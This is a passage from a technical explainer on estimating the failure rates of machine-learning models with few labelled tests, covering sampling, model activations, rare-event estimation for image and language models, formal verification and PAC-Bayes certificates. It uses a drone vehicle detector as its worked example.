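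Liu and colleagues used stratified sampling. They had a small model answer each question ten times, then sorted the questions into five groups by how much its answers differed in meaning. To approximate Neyman's allocation, they used the small model's consistency to guess how variable the larger model's results would be. Their method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling. On a set of graduate-level science questions, 22 labels gave the same precision as 30 chosen at random.

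On one benchmark, the method lowered the squared error by 16% on average, and an allocation based on the larger model's true results would have lowered it by only 17%. Allocating the labels better among those groups would therefore have gained almost nothing. To save more labels, a tester would need groups that separate right answers from wrong ones more sharply. A tester with access to the model could try grouping inputs by its internal activations.

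Developers may want to find the failures themselves as well as estimate their rate. *Operational Accuracy Assessment of CNN-Based Image Classifiers* (Guerriero, 2022) proposes DeepEST, a sampling method that seeks out misclassified images but still gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy. On the drone, the developer could then use one set of labels both to estimate the miss rate and to see what the detector misses.

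### Predicting a benchmark score from a few questions

Evaluators of language models often have question-by-question results from earlier models on the same benchmark. If those models almost always got certain questions right or wrong together, a new model may not need to answer all of them. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reported that 100 selected questions were enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions. The correct answers were already known, so using fewer questions mainly reduced how much the model had to be run.

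In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods for predicting a model's score, using 19 benchmarks. They gave each method the full results of some models, but a new model's answers to only 50 questions. They first split the models at random, so that the new ones resembled the old. They then used the weaker half to predict the scores of the top 30%, which is closer to the situation of a developer with an improved model.

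| Method | Average error, similar models | Average error, better models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on 50 random questions | 4.8 points | 4.6 points |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 points | 13.6 points |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 points | 12.8 points |
| Predictions corrected for bias | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |

Regression worked well for models similar to those it was fitted to, and searching for the best questions added little. For better models, the regression's errors were almost three times those of the simple average. A regression fitted to weak models uses no data on how strong models answer, and the method doesn't correct for the difference. The bias-corrected method in the last row, a form of prediction-powered inference, beat the simple average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks even for better models, though by a small margin.

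Zhang and colleagues also say that no method beats random sampling with twice as many questions. Their averages support this for the better models, where random sampling with 100 questions had an error of 3.1 points. The averages don't support it for similar models, where the error was 2.7 points for the best regression with 50 questions and 3.3 points for random sampling with 100.

Later work has improved the predictions, but they still require similar models. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, got smaller errors with a more flexible regression and questions that overlap less, except when they had very little data. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) uses a harder test that leaves out the whole family of the model being predicted. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a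 model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others and estimates how reliable each prediction is.

Random sampling remains hard to beat. *Random Is Almost Enough* (2026) compared ways of shortening benchmarks for AI agents. On one benchmark, a random tenth of the tasks gave an average error of 1.24 points. The tinyBenchmarks method gave 3.69 points with the same number of tasks, and the best method gave 1.09.

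The drone's buyer can seldom use benchmark prediction, because it requires results from many earlier detectors on the same scenes. Even with those results, the prediction would be least reliable for a new detector that works differently from the earlier ones.

### Comparing two versions

Developers often replace a detector with a slightly different version, and the buyer wants to know whether the new one is better. If both versions draw the same boxes in a scene, they either both find the vehicle or both miss it. Only the scenes where they disagree can affect the difference between their miss rates, and the tester can find those scenes without labels.

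Suppose two versions disagree on 300 of the 10,000 scenes. People label those 300 and find that only the new version detected the vehicle in 180, only the old version detected it in 100, and both missed it in 20. The new version therefore missed 80 fewer vehicles, so its miss rate in the 10,000 scenes is exactly 0.8 percentage points lower. The tester learns this from 300 labels, but still doesn't know either version's miss rate.

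*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that uses this idea to check each new version of a model automatically. A developer sets conditions, such as a minimum gain in accuracy and a limit on how many answers may change, and the system calculates how many labels it needs. The paper reports that this reduces the number of labels by up to two orders of magnitude for some common conditions.

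An anonymous draft of *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models* gives an example in which a team wants to measure the difference in accuracy between successive versions to within one percentage point, with 99.99% reliability. For 32 versions, when the developer doesn't see the results, the basic method needs about 267,000 labelled examples. If each version changes at most 10% of the answers, the difference varies much less from one example to the next, and about 29,000 are enough. When a new version arrives, the team can also label only the examples where its answers differ from the previous version's, which takes 2,188 labels.

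For a single version, the draft's basic formula gives about 198,000 labels, so 2,188 is about 90 times fewer. Part of the saving comes from the basic method being very cautious, since it estimates the two accuracies separately and assumes that each result varies as much as possible. A team that already compared the versions example by example would save less.

Comparing versions can also extend an earlier zero-failure result to a new version. Suppose the old detector passed 149 tests without a miss, which shows with 95% confidence that it misses at most 2% of vehicles. If the new detector disagrees with it on fewer than 3% of scenes, the new detector misses fewer than 5%, even if every disagreement is a new miss. The tester needs no new labels, although the confidence is slightly lower because the disagreement rate is an estimate.

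### Why zero-failure claims gain less

Methods that make an estimate more precise don't necessarily make an unacceptable detector less likely to pass a zero-failure test. They also have little information to use when no test fails. If the labelled scenes contain no misses, the estimated covariance between misses and predictions is zero, so PPI++ sets λ to zero and doesn't use the predictor. In active testing, the estimated error is zero, as is the ordinary standard error.

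Neyman's allocation can even weaken the guarantee. Suppose the tester divides the 59 tests almost equally, with 30 confident scenes and 29 unsure ones. A detector that misses 6.25% of vehicles in confident scenes and none in unsure ones has an overall miss rate of 5%, but passes 14% of the time. Lowering its chance of passing to 5% takes 47 tests in confident scenes, about as many as a random sample of 59 would contain.

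The tester can save many tests only by knowing something about the scenes that are tested less. If the detector never misses a vehicle in the confident 80% of scenes, an overall miss rate of 5% means a rate of 25% in the unsure 20%. Eleven tests there without a miss are enough, because a detector with that rate would pass all eleven only about 4% of the time (0.75¹¹). If the detector may miss up to 3% in the confident scenes, they could contribute 2.4 percentage points to the overall rate. That leaves 2.6 points for the unsure scenes, which is a miss rate of 13% within them, so the tester needs 22 tests there without a miss.

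| Highest possible miss rate in the confident 80% | Highest acceptable rate in the unsure 20% | Tests needed in the unsure 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 11 |
| 1% | 21% | 13 |
| 3% | 13% | 22 |
| 4% | 9% | 32 |
| 5% | 5% | 59 |

The saving disappears if the detector could miss as many as 5% of vehicles in the confident scenes. If it misses 7% there, those scenes alone add 5.6 percentage points to the overall miss rate, which puts it over the 5% limit. Testing only the unsure scenes may never reveal this, because a detector that finds every vehicle in them will pass no matter how many tests are run.

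High confidence scores are weak evidence that a model's output is correct. A detector might draw a high-scoring box round a shed and miss the white van beside it, and the tester would count the scene as high-confidence. Kossen and colleagues found that a classifier's own uncertainty underestimated some of its losses by orders of magnitude, because the classifier was confident in wrong answers.

The tester could check the confident scenes directly, but would need 99 tests without a miss to show that the detector misses at most 3% of vehicles there. With the 22 tests in the unsure scenes, the total would be 121, about twice as many as in the original plan.

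## Using the model's weights and internal activations

A tester with black-box access can see the detector's confidence scores, but these can be high when the detector is wrong. With model access, the tester can also see the weights and the **activations**, the numbers each layer of the network passes to the next as it processes an image. Testers have used this information to choose which inputs to label and to estimate the rate of very rare failures. With the weights, they can sometimes also prove that certain inputs never cause a failure.

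### Matching the activations of the operational data

In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) choose which images to label by using the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output. The network calculates its answer directly from these activations, so images with similar activations should tend to succeed or fail together. If the activations have the same distribution in the labelled sample as in the whole collection, the two should have about the same share of failures. By the law of total variance, the remaining variance in the estimated failure rate would then come only from differences in outcome among images with similar activations.

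The tester can't simply divide the images into groups by their activations. Fifty neurons with 20 ranges of values each would give far more combinations than there are images. Li and colleagues therefore match the neurons one at a time and ignore the links between them:

1. Run the network on every unlabelled image and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
2. Divide each neuron's range of values into 20 equal sections and calculate the share of images in each.
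3. Pick 30 images at random to start the sample.
4. Draw 300 random groups of five images, and add the group that brings the sample's shares closest to those of the whole collection.
5. Repeat step 4 until the sample is as large as the labelling budget allows, then label it and take the plain average of the results.

They measure closeness by cross entropy. For one neuron this is −Σ *P*(*z*) ln *Q*(*z*), where *P*(*z*) is the share of all images in section *z* and *Q*(*z*) is the share of the sample. Suppose a neuron has two sections, with 70% of all images in one and 30% in the other. A sample split 70/30 has a cross entropy of 0.61, one split 50/50 has 0.69 and one split 90/10 has 0.76. The algorithm minimises the average cross entropy over all neurons.

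Li and colleagues compared the method with random sampling in 20 experiments, using image classifiers (LeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50) and networks that predict steering angles. The variance of the method's accuracy estimates was between 0.375 and 0.708 times that of random sampling, so it typically needed about half as many labels for the same precision. On VGG-19 and ResNet-50, which sort photographs into 1,000 classes, the ratio was between 0.44 and 0.57. Choosing 100 images took eight seconds for a small LeNet and seven minutes for VGG-19.

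Li and colleagues also tried stratifying the images by the model's confidence. The most confident 80% of images got 20% of the labels, and the next 10% and the last 10% got 40% each. They tested both methods on networks that read handwritten digits. They swapped the labels of two digits in the training set to produce networks that did not fit the operating data.

| Training labels | Accuracy | Labels needed using confidence | Labels needed using activations |
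|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (LeNet-1) | 93.1% | 38% | 59% |
| Correct (LeNet-4) | 96.8% | 37% | 66% |
| Correct (LeNet-5) | 98.7% | 20% | 71% |
| 8 and 0 swapped | 79.5% | 326% | 50% |
| 7 and 1 swapped | 77.3% | 384% | 38% |
| 9 and 3 swapped | 79.1% | 292% | 48% |

The percentages are relative to random sampling. Both methods used the same networks, so the comparison is close to a direct test of what access to the model adds beyond its outputs. When the network fitted the data, the outputs alone saved more labels than the activations did. When it didn't, stratifying by confidence needed about three to four times as many labels as random sampling, probably because the network was confident in its wrong answers.

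Most of that penalty came from how Li and colleagues divided the labels. If errors are equally common at every level of confidence, using 20% of the labels on 80% of the images multiplies the variance by 0.8²/0.2 + 2 × 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25. Dividing the labels in proportion to group size would have avoided the penalty but saved less on the good networks. Activations are therefore most useful to a tester who cannot rule out that the model is confident when it is wrong.

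Using activations lowers the number of labels needed by less when the network is more accurate. If the drone's detector behaved like the two networks with accuracies nearest 95%, measuring its miss rate to within 2 percentage points would take roughly 270 to 300 labels instead of 457. The tester would first have to decide which activations represent a scene, because a detector's last layers have separate activations for many parts of the image.

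Li and colleagues argue that the plain average is unbiased, but their derivation assumes that the sample matches the whole collection exactly. The errors they measured include any bias from an imperfect match. The ordinary formulas for confidence limits assume random draws, so a tester should not apply them unchanged to a sample chosen this way.

The method may not shorten a zero-failure test either. Suppose all the vehicles the detector misses share one activation pattern, which occurs in 5% of scenes. A sample of 20 scenes that matched this share exactly would include one scene with the pattern and reveal the failure. But if misses are unrelated to activations, a detector with a 5% miss rate passes 20 tests 36% of the time. The tester usually needs labels to find out which is the case.

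### Later sampling methods

When a sample resembles the operational data and the model is accurate, most of the labeled inputs are ones the model gets right. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) addressed this with DeepEST, the method in the last section that seeks out misclassified images and corrects its estimate for this selection. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) reports that Li's method gives steadier estimates and DeepEST finds more failures.

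Guerriero and colleagues also tested five new sampling methods, which beat the existing ones in almost all their comparisons. For classifiers, they ran each method in three versions. One used the model's confidence, and the other two used measures of "surprise", or how unusual an image's activations are. Because the confidence version needs only the model's outputs, better statistical sampling may matter as much as access to the activations.

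*AcTracer* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) adapts the approach to language models. It records the activations of a middle layer just before the model produces the first word of its answer, then groups prompts with similar activations into equal-sized clusters. As labels arrive, it selects more prompts from clusters whose results appear to vary more. Within each cluster, it picks prompts so that the distribution of the model's confidence on them matches that of the whole cluster.

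Huang and colleagues report more accurate estimates than earlier methods gave on seven datasets and five language models. In their preliminary tests, a method that used only internal information and one that used only outputs were both unreliable. This supports combining the two, but a tester may not need the target model's activations. Berrada and colleagues used a smaller surrogate model for active testing and could choose good test questions without running the target model, so a buyer could try a surrogate before paying for the weights.

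### Neuron coverage

Another use of activations comes from software testing. Programmers measure how much of a program their tests run, because a test can't expose a fault in a line it never reaches. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed a counterpart for neural networks called neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold. They searched for inputs that raised coverage and made similar networks disagree, and found thousands of errors.

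Li and colleagues point out that a small number of inputs can activate nearly every neuron, so a tester who reaches that level of coverage can't stop there and assume the test set is adequate. *DeepGauge* (2018) therefore set a harder target, dividing each neuron's range into sections and counting how many the tests reach.

Critics questioned whether coverage helped these searches find errors. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), some members of Li's group reported that adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a network, occur throughout the space that the criteria divide up. They concluded that the earlier searches probably found errors because they were looking for adversarial examples, regardless of coverage.

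Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the claim more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They added higher coverage as an objective in existing attack algorithms. The resulting test sets exposed fewer defects, looked less natural and made the network favour some classes over others.

Yuanyuan Yuan and colleagues accepted in 2023 that neuron coverage correlated little with the quality of a test set, but argued that the early methods measured the wrong property. They proposed measuring how varied a whole layer's outputs are, taking account of how its neurons vary together, and reported that this tracked the diversity of tests and helped to find errors. Their evidence supports using such a measure to search for failures, but it doesn't show how often failures occur in use.

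Li and colleagues show that if every combination of activations were equally likely in use, matching the operational data, as their algorithm does, would amount to maximising coverage. Real inputs are distributed very unevenly, so a test set with high coverage contains too many unusual inputs and, like any debug test, cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

### Failures too rare to sample

It takes about three million tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in a million inputs (the rule of three). Several methods estimate failure rates this low with fewer tests by making failures more common in the sample and then correcting the estimate to account for this.

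These methods reduce the number of model runs more than the number of labels. They may test thousands of artificial inputs, so a program must decide whether each one caused a failure. For the drone, a tester could add simulated noise to a photograph of a known lorry. The right answer would stay the same, so a program could check the model's output.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution *q* in which failures are more common than in the real distribution *p*. It then weights each failure by how much less likely the input is in reality:

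P(failure) = E_*q*[(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)) × 1(*x* fails)],

where the last term is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose one input in 100,000 causes a failure, and *q* makes each of those inputs 10,000 times more likely. A tenth of the draws will then fail, and each failure has a weight of 1/10,000. A thousand draws with 100 failures give an estimate of (100/10,000)/1,000, or one in 100,000. Random sampling would take ten million draws to find as many failures.

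The average of many such estimates is correct, but a single estimate will usually be too low if *q* rarely draws some kind of failure. Suppose half the true failure probability comes from inputs that *q* draws only once in a million times. A run of 1,000 draws has a 99.9% chance of containing none of them, in which case the estimate will be about half the true probability. If a run does contain one, its weight is so large that the estimate will be about 500 times the true probability.

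Multilevel splitting approaches the failure in stages. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses a score that rises as the network gets closer to failing and reaches zero when it fails. The score for the lorry could be the detection threshold minus the detector's confidence that it is there.

The tester makes 10,000 noisy versions of the photograph, keeps the 10% with the highest scores, and copies these to get back to 10,000. The tester then changes each copy in small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its score below the lowest score kept in the previous round, and again keeps the top 10%. If five such rounds bring the scores close to zero and 40% of the copies fail in the next round, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁵ × 0.4, or four in a million.

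Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal methods had already shown that inputs could violate 172 of 500 stated properties. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Random sampling took about three minutes per property and missed the eight rarest violations, despite drawing ten billion samples. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes, while random sampling took about an hour.

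For this method, the tester needs only a numeric score for each input, not the weights. If the running estimate falls below a chosen threshold, the method stops and reports zero, so it can miss failures rarer than the threshold. It may also miss a sudden failure, such as one caused only by a particular sticker on the lorry, because the scores don't rise as the inputs get closer to it.

### Rare outputs of language models

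The weights become more useful when the inputs are text, because a tester can't alter text by small amounts as easily as an image. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often random text would make a model choose a particular token (a word or part of a word) next. They used transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, with one, two and four layers. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they measured with about four billion random inputs, but allowed each estimation method the equivalent of only 65,536 runs.

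Two of the methods used importance sampling guided by gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the target token's score. The first adjusts the probability of each input token separately. The second changes one token at a time in a longer random search, so it can find tokens that raise the score in combination. The first did better on the smaller models and the second did better on the larger ones.

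Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from activations, which doesn't require the tester to find any input that produces the target output. Their best version splits each activation into two parts, treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. This could work when an output requires two independent features. If each feature is present in one input in 10,000, a sample of 65,536 inputs will contain each about six or seven times, but almost certainly never both in the same input. Multiplying the two frequencies still gives the output's probability, about one in 100 million.

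Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both approaches beat random sampling. But the comparison favoured methods that often returned zero, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester would not know in practice.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) removed the adjustment and used an error measure that can handle estimates of zero. On the same models, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while extrapolation tended to overestimate. They also applied multilevel splitting to the activations, which gave estimates that were closer to the truth on average but varied more from token to token.

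Splitting usually did best when Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, but extrapolation did best when they penalised underestimates much more. A cautious buyer might therefore prefer extrapolation, even though it is usually less accurate. Parulekar and Liu warn that their estimates are not certified bounds, since some of the activations their method creates may not correspond to any real text. They tested no model with more than four layers.

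A tester can also try to calculate the probability from the weights without running the model on any inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this by tracking how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer. When the probability was below one divided by the number of samples, the calculation was more accurate than every sampling method in the comparison. However, the comparison used untrained networks with random weights.

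### Harmful answers and forecasts

A full-sized language model can give a harmless answer to the same question thousands of times and then give a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a given question in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They add a vector to the model's activations that makes harmful answers more likely, sample from this altered model, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

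The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates. From 500 answers, it could estimate that around one in 10,000 is harmful, whereas 500 ordinary answers would have about a 5% chance of including a harmful one. The tester needs the weights to alter the model. The experiments covered single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

Angell and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 questions when it always chose the most likely next token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each question 10,000 times with random sampling. They used another model to judge which answers were harmful, and the judge's mistakes matter a great deal with this many samples. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of questions at least once even if the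 model never gave a harmful answer.

Small changes in wording also changed the estimates by orders of magnitude. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion for one harmful question and 1.5 in a thousand for a reworded version. Ten thousand ordinary samples can't confirm the first figure, but the gap suggests that a tester should sample many wordings before claiming that a harmful answer is rare.

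*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) samples whole answers through successive changes. Its experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories, so they provide little evidence about safety failures.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead forecast how likely the worst question is to produce the unwanted behaviour when a model receives far more questions than the tester tried. They measure this probability for each test question, then fit a line to the ten highest values. The line relates the logarithm of the number of questions to −ln(−ln *p*), where *p* is the highest probability expected among that many questions.

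This means −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 questions and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. Individual results from the first 1,000 questions would probably have shown no failures.

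Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many questions as they had evaluated, mostly on Claude models from 2024. For dangerous chemical and biological instructions, the forecast for the worst question was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions was too low 72% of the time.

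Most of those tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a particular instruction for making chlorine gas. The model could give the same information in other words, so the probability of one sentence understates the overall risk. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the probability of any harmful answer. They used results from 30% of a set of reworded questions to predict the worst cases in the other 70%, and report that the predictions were reliable.

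The methods differ in how much access they need and in what makes their estimates too low.

| Method | Access needed | When the estimate can be too low |
|---|---|---|
| Multilevel splitting on inputs (Webb and colleagues) | A numeric score for each input | The failures are rarer than the stopping threshold |
| Gradient-guided sampling (Wu and Hilton) | The weights and the exact input distribution | The search finds few or no inputs that produce the output |
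| Extrapolation (Wu and Hilton) | The activations and the final layer's weights | The two parts of the activation tend to produce the output together |
| Splitting on activations (Parulekar and Liu) | The activations and the final layer's weights | Extreme activations are more common than the fitted distribution allows |
| Sampling from an altered model (Angell and colleagues) | The weights | The altered model or the judge misses some kinds of harmful answer |
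| Forecasting (Jones and colleagues) | Output probabilities, or many answers to each question | Users ask more dangerous questions than the tester did |

For the drone's 5% limit, ordinary labelled tests are simpler than any of these methods. Rare-event methods become worthwhile when the limit is far lower and a program can recognise failures. They also need a realistic distribution of inputs. A tester can't calculate importance-sampling weights for photographs without a way to calculate each photograph's probability. Accelerated driving simulation uses the same mathematics, but the tester can specify the probabilities of its inputs.

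### Proving that some inputs cannot fail

Formal verification tries to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in some region. For an image, this usually means proving that the network's answer stays the same if each pixel changes only within a small range. The verifier needs the weights to work out what every layer could produce for inputs in that region.

One approach carries ranges of values through the network. If a neuron calculates 2*a* − *b*, with *a* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier repeats this for each layer. If the lowest possible score for "vehicle" is still above the highest possible score for any other label, no permitted change can alter the answer. The ranges include some combinations of values that can't occur, so they grow as they pass through the layers, and the result may be inconclusive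 even when the network is safe.

An exact verifier avoids this by examining separate cases. Many networks use neurons that output zero for negative values and pass positive ones through unchanged. If 40 such neurons could each either output zero or pass their input through, there are about a trillion combinations, although a good verifier can rule out many at once.

In 2018, Webb and colleagues reported that exact methods could not handle common image classifiers. A method based on outer bounds ran out of memory on a small digit-recognition network when they allowed larger changes to the pixels. Verifiers have since improved, and α,β-CROWN, which has won several of the field's annual competitions, can handle some image networks with millions of parameters when the permitted changes are small.

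A proof that a network cannot fail in certain situations can replace tests if the tester knows how often those situations occur in use. Suppose a collision-avoidance network takes only the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and a proof covers situations that make up 60% of its operational profile. As with the scenes where the detector never misses in the last section, the tester then only has to rule out a failure rate of 12.5% in the remaining 40%, which takes 23 tests without a failure. About that many of the original 59 tests would have fallen in the remaining 40% anyway, so the proof replaces only the tests that would have fallen in the situations it covers.

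For photographs, the proven region contains almost none of the operational profile. A typical proof might allow each pixel to change by about 3% of its full range. Moving a white van one pixel against a dark road changes the pixels along its edge by much more than that, and the next van will be in a different place and light. Even a million such proofs, each around a different image, would probably cover hardly any of the scenes the drone will photograph.

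The proof also shows only that the answer stays the same, so someone still has to check that the answer for the original photograph was right. A proof could show the buyer that slight sensor noise won't make the detector stop detecting a particular lorry, but the buyer would still need all 59 tests.

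## Using the training data and the learning procedure

A developer who has already paid for 10,000 labelled training vehicles may object to labelling 59 more for testing. A tester with training access can see those examples, the detector's outputs on them and the program that trained the detector. If training examples could replace tests, the buyer might need no new tests.

### From training errors to a failure rate

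A detector can find all 10,000 vehicles in its training images and still miss most vehicles in new images. An extreme learning procedure could produce a detector that stores every training image with its answer and guesses on anything new. Ordinary training also picks one detector out of a vast number because it does well on the training images, so part of its success on them may be luck.

The simplest correction accounts for the number of detectors that training could have picked. If a detector is chosen without looking at the data and its failure probability is above ε, its chance of passing *n* independent examples without a mistake is below (1 − ε)^*n*, which is less than e^(−ε*n*). If training could have picked any of a million detectors, the chance that at least one bad detector passes is up to a million times larger. To keep the total risk at δ, the tester must limit each bad detector's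 chance of passing to a millionth of δ.

The shares need not be equal. Suppose the tester and developer agree before training on a code that describes every possible detector in bits, with no description forming the start of another. A detector with a *k*-bit description gets a share of 2^(−*k*) of the risk. The shares in such a code never add up to more than one, so the total risk stays within δ. Setting e^(−ε*n*) equal to δ2^(−*k*) and solving for ε gives the limit for a detector with no training errors:

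failure probability ≤ (*k* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *n*.

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls this the Occam's razor bound, because shorter descriptions get lower limits. At 95% confidence, a detector with a 1,000-bit description and 10,000 training examples has a limit of 7%. For a 5% limit, each bit of description adds about 14 to the number of examples needed, so a detector with a million-bit description would need about 14 million. A network with 60 million weights, stored at 32 bits each, would need about 27 billion examples for the same limit.

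In an ordinary test, *k* is zero. The tester fixes the detector before drawing the tests, so there is no choice of detector to correct for, and the formula becomes the rule of three. The developer must also fix the code before training, because a code invented afterwards could describe the trained detector in a single bit.

Langford proves that nobody can improve this bound much in general without more information about the learning problem. It helps to know, for example, that the model depends on only a few training examples, because the rest then serve almost as a test set. If the detector depends on 50 of its 10,000 examples and makes no mistakes on the other 9,950, Langford's "sample compression" bound puts its failure probability below about 3.2%. An algorithm called Pick-To-Learn can train neural networks this way (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, *Bound to Disagree*, 2026), but most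 networks learn from all their data.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

If a network still works after every weight shifts slightly at random, a rough description of each weight is enough. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") use this. Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a reference distribution *P* over possible weights, called a "prior" though it need not express anyone's beliefs. Training then produces a second distribution, *Q*, centred on weights that work well.

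The distance between the two distributions is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(*Q*‖*P*), which is the average of ln(*Q*/*P*) over weights drawn from *Q*. It plays the part of *k* ln 2 in the simpler bound. If *L̂* is the average error on the training data and *L* is the average failure probability in use, then with confidence 1 − δ,

kl(*L̂*‖*L*) ≤ [KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(2√*n*/δ)] / *n*,

where kl(*q*‖*p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). The limit is the largest *L* that satisfies the inequality. With no training errors, 10,000 examples and a divergence of 400, equivalent to about 580 bits, it is 4%.

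This guarantee covers a network that draws new weights from *Q* for every image. The drone would carry one fixed network, so the developer would need a further argument to extend the guarantee to it.

### Certificates for image classifiers

How useful such a bound is depends heavily on the choice of *P*. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With *P* centred on random weights, the best bound was 21.7% for a network whose test error was 5.1%. Training *P* on part of the data and calculating the bound from the rest lowered it to 1.6%, for a network whose test error was 1.0%.

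In the second case *Q* hardly differed from *P*, so the certificate was close to an ordinary test on held-out images, though slightly worse. A fixed network with the same error rate on 30,000 held-out images would have a 95% limit of about 1.4%.

*Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) gives an upper bound of 73.8% on the error rate for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, without using a trained reference. Random guessing has an error rate of 90%. The paper concedes that PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are much weaker than the results of an ordinary train/test split, and that training the reference on CIFAR-10 data amounts to such a split.

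Newer methods bound the error without measuring the weights. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) certified upper bounds on error of 8.8% to 9.4% for convolutional networks whose test errors were 0.8% to 1.0%. A bound based on the weights was above 100% for every network and 947% for the largest network.

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, split the training data into five parts and train a trial network on four of them. They use the fifth part to measure the error rate of a simple classifier that labels each image by its nearest neighbours in the trial network's last hidden layer. They add this error rate to the rate at which the classifier disagrees with the trial network and the rate at which the trial network disagrees with the final network, trained on all five parts. They need new images, but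 no labels, to measure the last rate.

| Certificate | Image set | Certified error | Images held out from training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks*, random reference | MNIST | 21.7% | No |
| *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks*, trained reference | MNIST | 1.6% | Yes |
| García-Pérez and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 73.8% | No |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 12.4% | Yes |
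| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 44.6% | Yes |

Göring and colleagues also certified an error of at most 23.1% for a nearest-neighbour classifier on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Its measured error was 20.9%. The classifier used features from a network already trained on other data, so this certificate too came from held-out images.

A tester who only wants the final number can skip the nearest-neighbour classifier. Testing the trial network directly on the fifth part always gives a limit at least as low, because the network can be wrong only where the classifier is wrong or the two disagree.

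The shortened method could work for the drone, much as a low disagreement rate can extend a test result from an old detector to a new one. Suppose a trial detector learns from 8,000 of the 10,000 labelled vehicles and misses 40 of the other 2,000. Its miss rate is at most 2.7%, with 97.5% confidence. The developer then trains the final detector on all 10,000 and runs both detectors on 10,000 unlabelled scenes. If they disagree on 150, their disagreement rate in use is at most 1.8%, also with 97.5% confidence. Adding the two limits gives the final detector a miss rate of at most 4.5%, with 95% confidence, and the developer needs no new labels.

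This works only if the 10,000 vehicles match the operational profile and the developer keeps each flight within one part. The saving comes from using the 2,000 labels both to test the trial detector and to train the final one. Bazinet and colleagues similarly use disagreement to transfer a guarantee from a simpler model to the network that the developer wants to use.

### Certificates for language models

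For language models, these certificates mostly concern how well a model predicts the next token. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first certificates that guarantee better performance than random guessing, for heavily compressed models. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) notes that those models wrote ungrammatical text. It treats each token, rather than each document, as a data point, and certifies models with up to 70 billion parameters.

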